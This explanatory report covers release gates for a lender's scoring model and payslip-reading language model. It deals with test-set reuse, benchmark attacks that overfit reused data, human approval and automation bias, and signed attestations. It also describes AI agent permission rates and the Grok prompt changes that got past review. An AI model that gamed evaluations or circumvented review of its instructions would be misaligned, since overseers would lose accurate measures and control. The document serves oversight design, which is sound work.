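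Staff need to read about 460 letters to estimate a fault rate of about 5 per cent to within two percentage points. Finding one faulty letter among 59 doesn't show that the rate is as high as 5 per cent, because the chance of finding at least one is 45 per cent even when only 1 per cent of letters are faulty. If staff read n letters and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which is 1 per cent for 300 letters.

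### Reusing the same test set

These calculations assume that nobody used the test data to choose the model. In practice, developers see a result, change something and test again on the same loans. Suppose a team tries 50 settings, each with a true accuracy of 86 per cent. If their errors are independent, luck will raise the best score on 200 test loans to between 91 and 92 per cent on average. On 10,000 loans, luck adds less than one percentage point.

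Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models to measure the effect of choosing settings on the test set. This raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on one image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models hardly changed, and the best model stayed the same.

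This is less reassuring for a release gate than for a leaderboard. The rankings held because every model gained by a similar amount, but a gate often compares a score with a fixed limit. When only one model was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. The lender would make this unfair comparison if its developers tuned only the June version, and not the May version, on the test loans. Developers who learn from each result could also overfit more than the experiment did, because it chose settings at random.

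Sun and colleagues tested that more adaptive situation. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and they used the same 2,000 examples every round to decide which to keep. Always keeping the best-scoring version led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of accepted changes. A Bonferroni-style correction across all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated these, but the classifier improved by only 2.4 percentage points instead of 7.0. With the same correction and 10,000 examples, it improved by 6.9 points, so the correction had limited improvement mainly because the test set was small.

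Their own method, REUSE, tells the developer only whether a change was accepted, and demands stronger evidence as the process continues. It made no false promotions and improved the classifier by 7.0 points even with 2,000 examples. For a lender that tests one version a month, the error allowed in month t after p earlier promotions is:

0.05 ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C]

C is the number of ways the p promotions could have been distributed across the earlier months. The first version may use an error rate of 1.25 per cent, so if it disagrees with the current one on 100 loans, it must be right on at least 62 of them. If the lender accepts every version, the twelfth must be right on at least 74. This suits a lender that wants proof of improvement, but it is very strict for one that only needs to know that a retrained model is no worse.

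Withholding scores also makes it harder for developers to fix a blocked model, but detailed feedback is risky. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker could see results for each task, its model came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95 per cent of trials. This fell to 49 per cent when the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. These attacks were deliberate, and it is unclear how often the problem arises in ordinary development. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes more reassuring evidence from new versions of established test sets, where scores fell but most improvements carried over.

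The lender can give developers detailed results on one set of loans and only a pass or fail on a second set, which it replaces as newer loans mature. Where labelled data are too scarce for that, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers procedures that use the similarity between successive model versions to reuse a small test set.

### When the model's answers vary

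The scoring model gives an applicant the same score each time, but the language model that reads payslips may give different answers for the same payslip. *Dating the Model* (2026) attributes this to conditions that users often can't control, such as the hardware, the numerical precision and how many requests the supplier processes together. The current date in the hidden instructions can also change the output.

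A test score therefore varies both with the choice of payslips and with the answers the model happens to give. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two:

variance of the score = (between + within ÷ R) ÷ N

N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs on each. "Between" measures how much the success rate varies between questions, and "within" measures how much the answers to the same question vary. Across 16 models and 99 programming problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent for the most variable. On about 80 per cent of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little randomness to average out. The researchers used a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would probably help more at a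 higher one.

If the payslip reader behaves like the median model, reading 300 payslips five times each narrows the interval by about 11 per cent compared with reading them once. Reading 600 different payslips once each narrows it by 29 per cent and takes fewer than half as many readings. The lender must not count five readings each of 300 payslips as 1,500 separate payslips. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

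For a fixed set of problems, the same mistake made the intervals about twice as wide as they should have been. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The lender needs the general figure to decide whether to release the payslip reader. It can use the narrower interval for a fixed set when it reruns the same payslips each day.

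To recognise an update by the supplier, the lender has to know how much the daily score varies when nothing has changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gives the standard error of an estimated standard deviation as roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2(N − 1)), where N is now the number of runs. The uncertainty is about 24 per cent with ten runs and about 10 per cent with fifty, so the lender should collect several weeks of daily scores before setting the alarm limit.

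## Making the human approval a real decision

Some of the lender's test results fall in a middle zone where the pipeline can neither pass nor block a version, so the approver decides. If she approves every version that reaches her, her review only adds delay.

The Financial Stability Board, which sets global standards for finance, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. The draft describes human oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An approver also needs time, and evidence she can absorb in that time.

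### What the approver needs

The approver of a credit-scoring model must be able to read its test results, even if she couldn't build the model herself. If the approval rate for over-60s is 0.82 times the rate for younger applicants, she should know to ask whether that figure comes from 200 people per group or 2,000. She also has to know the lending business, because a test report won't show that the lender withdrew its student loan in April. If nobody at the lender has both kinds of knowledge, the approver can have the validator beside her when she decides.

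The approver should also be independent of the release deadline, and keeping her outside the development team doesn't guarantee that. The FSB's draft keeps testing, risk management and audit separate from developers. But suppose the approver reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on launching a version in June. She then has nearly as much reason to want it released as the people who built it. The lender could have her report to the chief risk officer instead and keep release dates out of her objectives.

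An approver has authority only if her refusal stands. If the head of lending can overrule her with a phone call, he is the real approver, and the model registry should name him. The lender can allow an appeal to one named senior manager, who must record the reasons for overruling her. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that the new rules require a person with competence, training and authority, but nobody specifies who that person is.

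Incentives are harder to get right. Approvers tend to approve if their managers count on-time releases, and to refuse if their managers count only incidents, since nobody blames them for blocking a good version. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, but most organisations have no way to measure that quality.

The lender's approver has 150 hours a year to review 22 changes. If each of the twelve monthly versions takes her three hours, she has more than eleven hours for each of the other ten changes. That should be enough, but only if the evidence arrives early. If it arrives an hour before the release, she has only that hour to review it. The pipeline can enforce a minimum gap, such as two working days, between sending her the evidence and the earliest release.

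### A page of evidence

A full set of test reports for one version might run to a hundred pages, and an approver who receives all of it will probably read the summary. The lender should therefore design the summary with care. For the June version, it could look like this:

| Item | June version |
|---|---|
| Failed | Approval rate for under-25s falls by 7 points, from 38 to 31 per cent. Limit: 5 points. Likely range: 4.8 to 9.2. Both versions scored the same 1,000 people. |
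| Borderline | Approval rate for over-60s is 0.82 times the rate for younger applicants. Minimum: 0.80. Likely range: 0.77 to 0.88, from 2,000 people per group. |
| Borderline | Ranking accuracy is 78.2 per cent. Declared level: 78. May version: 78.6. Original version: 79.3. |
| Passed | 17 of 20 checks (list attached) |
| Missing results | None |
| Changes since May | One more month of repayment records; supplier updated the payslip reader on 19 May; same algorithm, inputs and cut-off |
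| Known limits | No repayment records for refused applicants; no recession in the training data; only about 200 self-employed women over 60 |
| Rollback | Return to the May version; the team last rehearsed this on 20 May, and it took 15 minutes |
| Alarms after release | Approval rate for any age group moves by more than 5 points; accuracy falls below 78 per cent |
| Decision | Approve, approve with limits on use, or refuse, with reasons |

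The page puts the failed result first because the approver could overlook it in a list of 20 checks. It also states how the lender measured the result. Both versions scored the same people, so the withdrawn student loan is a weak explanation for the fall. The update to the payslip reader is a more plausible explanation because the new reader may treat part-time wages differently. The approver can ask the team to investigate this before anyone retrains the model.

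The accuracy row includes two earlier figures because the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a point since the original version, although no single month looked alarming.

The pipeline should fill in the page from the registry, so that the developer can't choose which results look borderline. The developer can add a comment under their own name. The page leaves out the validator's recommendation until the approver has formed her own first view.

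In this case she should probably refuse. The May version is still running, so waiting would do little harm, while the June version would turn down roughly one in five of the under-25s whom the May version would approve. If the only problem were the 0.82 ratio, she might approve the June version for 5 per cent of traffic and ask for another month of applications from over-60s.

### Boards that approve nearly everything

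The best-known figures on whether approval works come from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA analysed more than a million changes that a sample of 23 firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Of the nearly 68,000 major changes the firms made, 3.8 per cent caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. The FCA suggested that many boards may act more as "flight control" than as assurance.

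Major changes can be expected to cause more incidents with or without a board, because firms apply that label to high-risk or high-impact changes. The figures therefore don't establish that the boards were useless. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller ones. To measure what the boards contributed, the FCA would have needed a set of similar major changes that no board had reviewed.

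The approval rate is even less informative. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes, of which 60 would cause an incident. Each of the following boards approves 94 per cent of them:

| Board | Bad changes stopped | Sound changes stopped | Incidents among the 940 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Has some skill | 24 of 60 | 36 | 3.8% |
| Rejects at random | About 4 of 60 | About 56 | 6.0% |

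These boards differ in their catch rate, the share of bad changes that they stop. Firms can't work out the catch rate from the incident rate either. The board with some skill has incidents in 3.8 per cent of the changes it approves, but a board that approved everything would have the same incident rate if only 38 of the 1,000 changes were bad.

The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm in the sample made about 3,000 major changes. At 3.8 per cent, more than 110 of them would have caused an incident, and a board with no rejections would have refused none of them. Such a board may still have done some good, since developers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will read their work, and a board can send a change back for repairs without recording a rejection. Some incidents were also probably impossible to foresee. The lender can reduce this uncertainty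 by recording "approved after repairs" and "withdrawn" as separate outcomes.

The FCA also found that firms had proportionally fewer incidents if their governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, or if they released smaller changes more often. These are correlations in a small sample, and well-run firms may simply do both, but the second finding fits the lender's situation. If the team adds bank transactions and raises the cut-off in the same release, the approver can't easily tell which change caused a fall in approvals.

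Workshop participants also stressed well-tested plans for rolling back a failed change, including what to tell customers in the meantime. No board stops every bad change, so the rollback row on the evidence page matters even when every check has passed.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking it. It leads people to follow wrong suggestions and to miss problems because the computer didn't flag them. The second error is the main risk for an approver who sees "all checks passed".

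Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

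Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given correct advice scored 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73 per cent.

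The size of the effect may not carry over, because these doctors were judging individual patients and the lender's approver has hours to study a single release. Bad versions are also rare, which is a difficulty the doctors didn't have. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An approver who has seen eleven sound versions in a row may well read the twelfth less closely, although reading a test report isn't a visual search.

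AI coding tools are a more extreme case, because users may get permission requests many times an hour. Claude Code, for example, needs approval before it runs commands or edits files, and Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. As with the boards, the approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are presumably harmless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let an AI agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They still seem to be paying attention, but many appear to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

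Reviewers may also hand the review to an AI. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The lender's approver could paste the evidence page into a chatbot and ask whether to sign. The lender should decide in advance whether to allow this, because otherwise it may believe it has a human check when it has a second automated one.

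### Testing the approver with planted faults

The FSB's draft recommends assessing whether people oversee AI effectively. The most direct way is to give the approver some releases with known faults and count how many she stops. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

Suppose the lender plants 20 faults over time and the approver catches 12. Her catch rate is 60 per cent, but 20 is a small sample. A standard 95 per cent interval, known as the Wilson interval, is:

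{p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√[p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²]} ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share caught (0.6), n is the number of planted faults (20) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 39 to 78 per cent. The lender can therefore rule out that the approver catches nearly all faults or almost none, but it can't tell whether she catches more than half. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take more than 90 planted faults.

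The lender can't plant even 20 faults a year in live reviews, because the approver sees only 22 real changes. It could instead hold an exercise twice a year with archived evidence pages, some of them altered. One page might show approval rates from the wrong month, another might omit a group that failed, and a third might list a rollback version that the team has since deleted. A couple of unannounced faults in live reviews would also help, provided the pipeline can't release the planted version if she approves it.

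The exercise should also include sound versions, because an approver who refuses everything would catch all 20 faults. If an approver refuses three of 20 sound versions, the lender knows that she delays roughly one good release in seven.

The exercise will probably overstate how well the approver catches faults in ordinary work. She knows it is an exercise, and half the pages are faulty, whereas in ordinary work faults are rare and easier to miss. The exercise also covers only the kinds of fault its designers thought of, so someone from outside the team, perhaps the validator, should base some of the faults on real incidents at other firms.

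Even a rough catch rate is useful for planning. If 5 per cent of the changes that reach the approver are bad, she sees about one bad change a year. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, she stops about three every five years. The lender can compare that with what better automated checks would achieve for the same money.

### Other ways to improve the decision

To reduce deference, the approver can record a provisional decision before she sees anyone else's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

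At the lender, the approver would read the individual results, write "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the validator's recommendation. If she and the validator disagree, they should have to talk before she makes a final decision. This partly addresses the risk that she stubbornly sticks to her first answer, and disagreements should be rare enough for the conversations to take little time.

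**Written reasons.** In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An approver who only has to explain delays may become faster without becoming more careful.

Approvers given an empty comment box will soon just write "looks good". A specific question is harder to answer without reading the page. The lender could ask the approver which result came closest to failing, why that result is acceptable, and what would make her reverse her decision after release. An auditor can later compare her answers with the evidence.

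The main argument for limiting how many releases an approver reviews each day is that she has more time for each one. If she has six working hours and receives twelve releases, she can spend half an hour on each. With a limit of two, she can spend three hours on each. The limit also needs a rule for any releases beyond it. If they go live automatically, developers will learn to avoid review by submitting on busy days.

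Sending the approver fewer requests is usually better. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer, where it could work freely, cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. The lender similarly leaves 290 routine changes a year to automated checks. This helps only if the checks are good, because nobody reads those changes.

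If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of faults independently, together they catch 84 per cent, because both miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they overlook the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems.

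A second signature will therefore probably add little if both people read the same page and one can see that the other has approved. The lender would gain more by giving them different jobs. For a new data source, a credit specialist could examine whether bank transactions make sense as a predictor, and a statistician could examine the tests, each without seeing the other's decision. The FCA's workshop participants similarly wanted experts to review changes from both a technical and a business perspective. Separate reviews cost more, so the lender should probably reserve them for the few changes that are hardest to undo.

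### Does a person in the loop matter more than accountability?

Some financial officials question relying on human approval. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. In a speech the following month, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants had told the Bank that traditional validation and control concepts were coming under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes.

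There is a good argument for making a senior manager answer for the whole process. A reviewer who can't keep up with a system makes it look supervised, and she may take the blame when something goes wrong, even though other people set the targets and bought the software. A manager who is accountable has a reason to pay for better tests, monitoring and staff, and can limit what a system may do if it is too fast or too complex for anyone to check its individual actions.

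The argument is strongest where there are many decisions and little time for each. Breeden was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or make payments, which could act far too often for anyone to follow. At the lender, the argument applies to the 200,000 decisions a year about applicants, and it would apply to an approver who had to sign all 300 small changes. It is much weaker against a gate that opens about twice a month, where the approver has hours to read the evidence and waiting does little harm.

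Accountability also tends to come after the harm. If the June version treats young applicants unfairly, the lender may not find out until complaints arrive months later. By then the model has scored tens of thousands of people, and disciplining a manager won't get loans for those it wrongly turned down. An approval gate lets the accountable manager, or someone acting for them, reject the version before it scores any applicants. A person may also notice a problem that no test covers, such as a suspiciously high accuracy figure.

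The FSB's final guidance, published in October, calls for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses, according to the Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

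The two positions can be reconciled. The FSB's June draft lists several forms of oversight. People can approve every decision, which may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed. They can also intervene only when something looks wrong, or use AI to help them monitor other AI. A lender could require human approval for every model release and use the other two forms for decisions about applicants, with one executive answerable for all of it.

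That executive needs information as well as a title. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing designs rarely connect human accountability with the evidence that pipelines and monitoring produce. At the lender, the executive should be told the approver's catch rate, which refusals were overruled and which incidents followed an approval. If the approver catches only one planted fault in five, the executive can give her more time, replace her or spend the money on automated checks.

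## Making sure only the approved model runs

An approver's decision protects applicants only if the version she reviewed is the one that scores them. Suppose the lender's approver signs off version 1.3 on Monday. On Tuesday a developer corrects what looks like a harmless rounding error and saves the model as version 1.4. On Wednesday the deployment script fetches the version labelled "latest", and version 1.4 goes live without approval. The registry still shows an approval for that week, but it was for version 1.3.

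The mistake was possible because the label can move. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. Its *Requirements for producing source* forbids moving or deleting a tag that marks a release. Some model registries use movable names by design. Databricks, which sells a platform for training and serving models, describes a process in which the release system gives a version the alias "Champion" after someone approves it. Anyone who can move that alias can change which model is live. Deploying by version number is safer, but it doesn't help if someone can replace the file stored as version 1.3.

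### From a digest to a refusal

The remedy is to attach the approval to the artifact digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever a file does. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character string.

A model is normally several files. The lender's model consists of the weights, a list of inputs, the settings and a script that prepares each application for scoring. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends listing the digests of all the files in one manifest and signing the manifest, because separate signatures for each file can become inconsistent. A root digest calculated from the manifest then identifies the whole model. A person or program signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

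An attestation adds a claim to the digest. In the format set out in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open framework for recording how software was made, each statement has a subject (the files, identified by digest), a type and the claim itself. The lender needs at least two attestations for each version:

| Part | Test attestation | Approval attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Root digest of version 1.3 | Root digest of version 1.3 |
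| Type | Test result | Release approval |
| Claim | Results of the 20 checks; digest of the rules and limits | Decision, reasons, largest permitted share of traffic |
| Signer | The test job | The approver, with a key that only she can use |

The lender's pipeline would use them as follows:

1. When training ends, the pipeline calculates the digests and signs the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between training and publication.
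2. The test job checks those exact files and signs the results.
3. The approver reads the evidence page, which shows the root digest, and signs her decision.
4. A policy engine verifies both attestations and signs a summary. In SLSA's format, the summary gives the digest of the model, the policy applied, the time and either "PASSED" or "FAILED".
5. The production server recalculates the digests just before it loads the model into memory. If they don't match a passing summary from a signer it trusts, it refuses to load the model.

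Version 1.4 has a different root digest, so it has no approval and the server rejects it. The previous model keeps running. The server should store the summary and public keys locally so that it can restart the approved model even when the signing service is down.

The server has to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid. If a developer signs an "approval" with his own key, the signature is valid, but he isn't the approver. SLSA therefore tells users to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier.

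Much of the software for this exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common signature format and a tool that signs or verifies a model with one command. The signature is a separate file, so adding it doesn't alter the model. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, has integrated it into NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs. But in 2025 the format did not yet support extra fields, such as compliance details, so the lender would need a separate attestation for the approval.

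### What a signature leaves open

A signature on a test result proves which job produced it but not that the job measured the right thing. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A signed approval also stays valid after the lender withdraws the model. If the lender withdrew the April version because of a fault, the files would still match their signed approval, so the server would load them again. The lender therefore needs a list of withdrawn digests that the server checks each time it loads a model.

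Any change to the files after approval, even a legitimate one, breaks the match. If engineers compress the approved model to make it faster, the compressed version has a new digest and may score some applicants differently. The lender should compress the model first, then test and approve the compressed version.

A small lender may not need signatures if it restricts permissions so that only the pipeline can write to the registry and only the registry can supply the production server. SLSA rejects relying on permissions alone because such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". That seems true of large companies, but less so of a firm with one model and one server. Comparing digests takes almost no effort and would have stopped version 1.4, so the lender should start there. Signatures matter more once insiders or stolen passwords are a serious concern, because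 they mean an attacker needs a signing key as well as access to the registry.

### Who can change what

Separation of duties depends on settings that teams often leave at their defaults. On GitHub, a service for storing and releasing code, a team can require a reviewer's approval before a job deploys to production. Several details can weaken this gate:

- A team can list up to six reviewers, but GitHub needs only one of them to approve. If the lender wants both a credit specialist and a statistician to approve a new data source, it has to set up two gates in a row.
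- Reviewers can approve deployments they started themselves unless an administrator turns on a setting that prevents it. The setting has existed only since October 2023, when GitHub's *Prevent self-reviews for secure deployments across Actions environments* (2023) announced it.
- Administrators can bypass the rules by default, according to GitHub's documentation, though a team can switch this off.
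- On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only for public code, as GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains. A lender with private code would need the Enterprise plan.

GitHub also withholds an environment's stored passwords and keys from a job until someone approves it. If the lender keeps the production password only in that environment, a developer can't bypass the approval gate by writing a different deployment script.

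Databricks offers a three-step deployment job in which approval depends on evaluation and deployment depends on approval. In Databricks' example code, the approval step reads a tag on the model version, so anyone who can set that tag can approve a release. The job also runs with the model owner's credentials. Databricks warns that someone with permission only to create a model version could therefore run any code as part of the job. It recommends running the job under a separate service account with minimal permissions.

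The gate's rules and limits need at least as much protection as the model. SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to every change. Their approval applies only to the final revision, so if a reviewer agrees to raise the limit on under-25s from 5 to 5.5 points and the developer then changes it to 8, the change needs another review. Two developers facing the same deadline could satisfy SLSA's rule, however. The lender should keep its limits in a separate repository and require the validator's approval for every edit. One way of dividing the permissions is:

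| Person or account | Can do | Can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Submit code and candidate models | Approve a release, edit a limit or deploy |
| Validator | Propose limits and review changes to them | Change a limit or release a model |
| Approver | Sign or refuse a release | Edit the model, its results or the limits |
| Platform engineer | Maintain the pipeline and servers | Sign an approval or switch off the gate |
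| Deployment account | Load a version that has valid attestations | Create a model or sign an attestation |

Someone could still switch a rule off for an hour, release a version and switch the rule back on. Under SLSA, a control that lapses counts as continuous only from a new starting point, and any version added during the gap no longer counts as protected. Recording the digest of the rules in every test attestation also helps, because the production server can then reject results produced under an edited rule.

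### Routes without a gate

All of this protects the model's files, but the lender treats the prompt, document index, settings and supplier's model version as parts of the same release. It therefore has to find every way someone could change one of them outside the pipeline.

| Route | Example at the lender | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new instruction makes the payslip reader count bonuses as regular pay | Approve the digest of the full instructions |
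| Configuration | An administrator raises the cut-off to 610 on a settings page | Keep the cut-off in a reviewed file and make the page read-only |
| Feature switch, which turns part of a program on or off without a new release | An engineer activates bank transactions as an input | List the permitted position of every switch in the manifest |
| Document index | A rebuild drops the current lending policy from the underwriters' search assistant | Build the index as a new version, test it and then switch over |
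| Supplier update | The payslip model changes on the supplier's servers | Agree a fixed version and advance notice; rerun known payslips daily |

Checking the manifest when the server loads the model isn't enough for settings that the program reads while running. If an engineer changes one of these settings, the server may not check again until its next restart, perhaps weeks later. The program should verify each new setting before using it and keep the old one if verification fails.

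Unapproved changes are hardest to prevent when they come from a supplier's update, because the lender doesn't control the release. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes by third parties, and firms complained that suppliers often didn't tell them about changes. Third parties accounted for 18 per cent of the incidents that financial firms reported to the FCA in 2019. Changes caused 22 per cent of these third-party incidents, or about 4 per cent of all reported incidents. Firms in the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to reduce the risk.

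### Prompt changes at xAI

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since xAI let the public read its prompts. But the public could object only after the prompt was live, so publishing prompts could not stop an unapproved change from taking effect.

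At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

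xAI didn't explain how the person got round the review, so it is hard to tell which control failed. Still, the production system evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through the review. If it had required a signed approval for the prompt's digest, avoiding the review would not have been enough. The person would also have needed the approver's key or the power to turn off the check.

Grok failed again in July, when it posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to code elsewhere in the system, which had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that some of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed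 a new prompt.

A review of the prompt file could have missed the July change because the instructions came in through the code. The lender should therefore calculate the digest from the complete standing instructions that its program assembles from all sources and sends to the payslip reader. Otherwise the approved file could stay the same while the model received different instructions.

### An approved file that crashed computers

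By contrast, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update on 19 July 2024, the file that ran was the one that had passed the check. The case involved ordinary software, not the company's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. It receives frequent updates containing patterns to look for, which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data, not code.

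CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. The definition for one type of pattern listed 21, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Tests didn't reveal this because they used a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. Four updates in March and April worked for the same reason. One of the patterns released in July required a specific value in field 21. The automated validator expected 21 inputs and passed it. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

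Signatures would not have prevented this, because customers received exactly the file that the validator had passed. The lender could make a similar mistake if its test script replaced a missing income with the average while the live service treated it as zero. The model would pass every test and then refuse people whose income was missing. Running the release tests through the same software that serves live applications would reveal the difference.

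The file also went to customers without a staged release. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but pattern updates had none of these protections. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July to bring about 99 per cent of sensors back online.

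### Enforcing staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike has since added release stages for pattern updates. An update that passes its first small release moves to successively larger groups of computers, and the company waits at each stage to collect data. If problems appear, the company rolls the update back.

Stages only protect people if nobody can skip them. The lender's approval attestation can include a maximum share of traffic, say 5 per cent, and the program that distributes applications between versions can enforce that limit. Moving to 25 per cent then requires another signed record, which the pipeline may issue only after every measure has stayed within its limit for a minimum period. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar gradual shift for teams moving live traffic to models in a new registry, but a traffic setting that any engineer can edit does little to stop someone from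 skipping a stage.

For automatic rollback, the lender needs to set a rule before release. With 5 per cent of traffic, the June version would decide about 50 applications in two days. If the normal approval rate is 50 per cent, the lender could return to the May version if the June version approves 15 or fewer of its first 50. A sound version would trigger this rule by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. A faulty version that approves only 20 per cent of applicants would trigger it about 97 per cent of the time. The rule would almost never catch a fall of a few percentage points. Detecting a fall that small requires the larger samples used before release.

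The monitoring program that triggers the rollback should be allowed to reduce a version's share or restore an approved version, but not to increase a share. A false alarm then only delays the lender's rollout, and an attacker who takes over the monitor can't use it to release anything new. The May version must also still work. If the June release changed the format of the application data, for example, the May version might not be able to read it.

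### Emergency overrides

Sometimes the lender can't wait for the normal approval. Suppose the model has a fault that makes it wrongly refuse applicants, the previous version has the same fault, and the approver is on a flight. An emergency override lets the repair go live, but it can also become the usual way to avoid the gate.

Firms in the FCA's review made more than 33,000 emergency changes in 2019. These were typically 3 to 5 per cent of all changes, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. For the lender, with 312 changes a year, 3 to 5 per cent would be about 9 to 16 emergency changes, and 20 per cent would be about 62, more than one a week. At that rate, either its systems would be unusually fragile or staff would be using the override for ordinary work.

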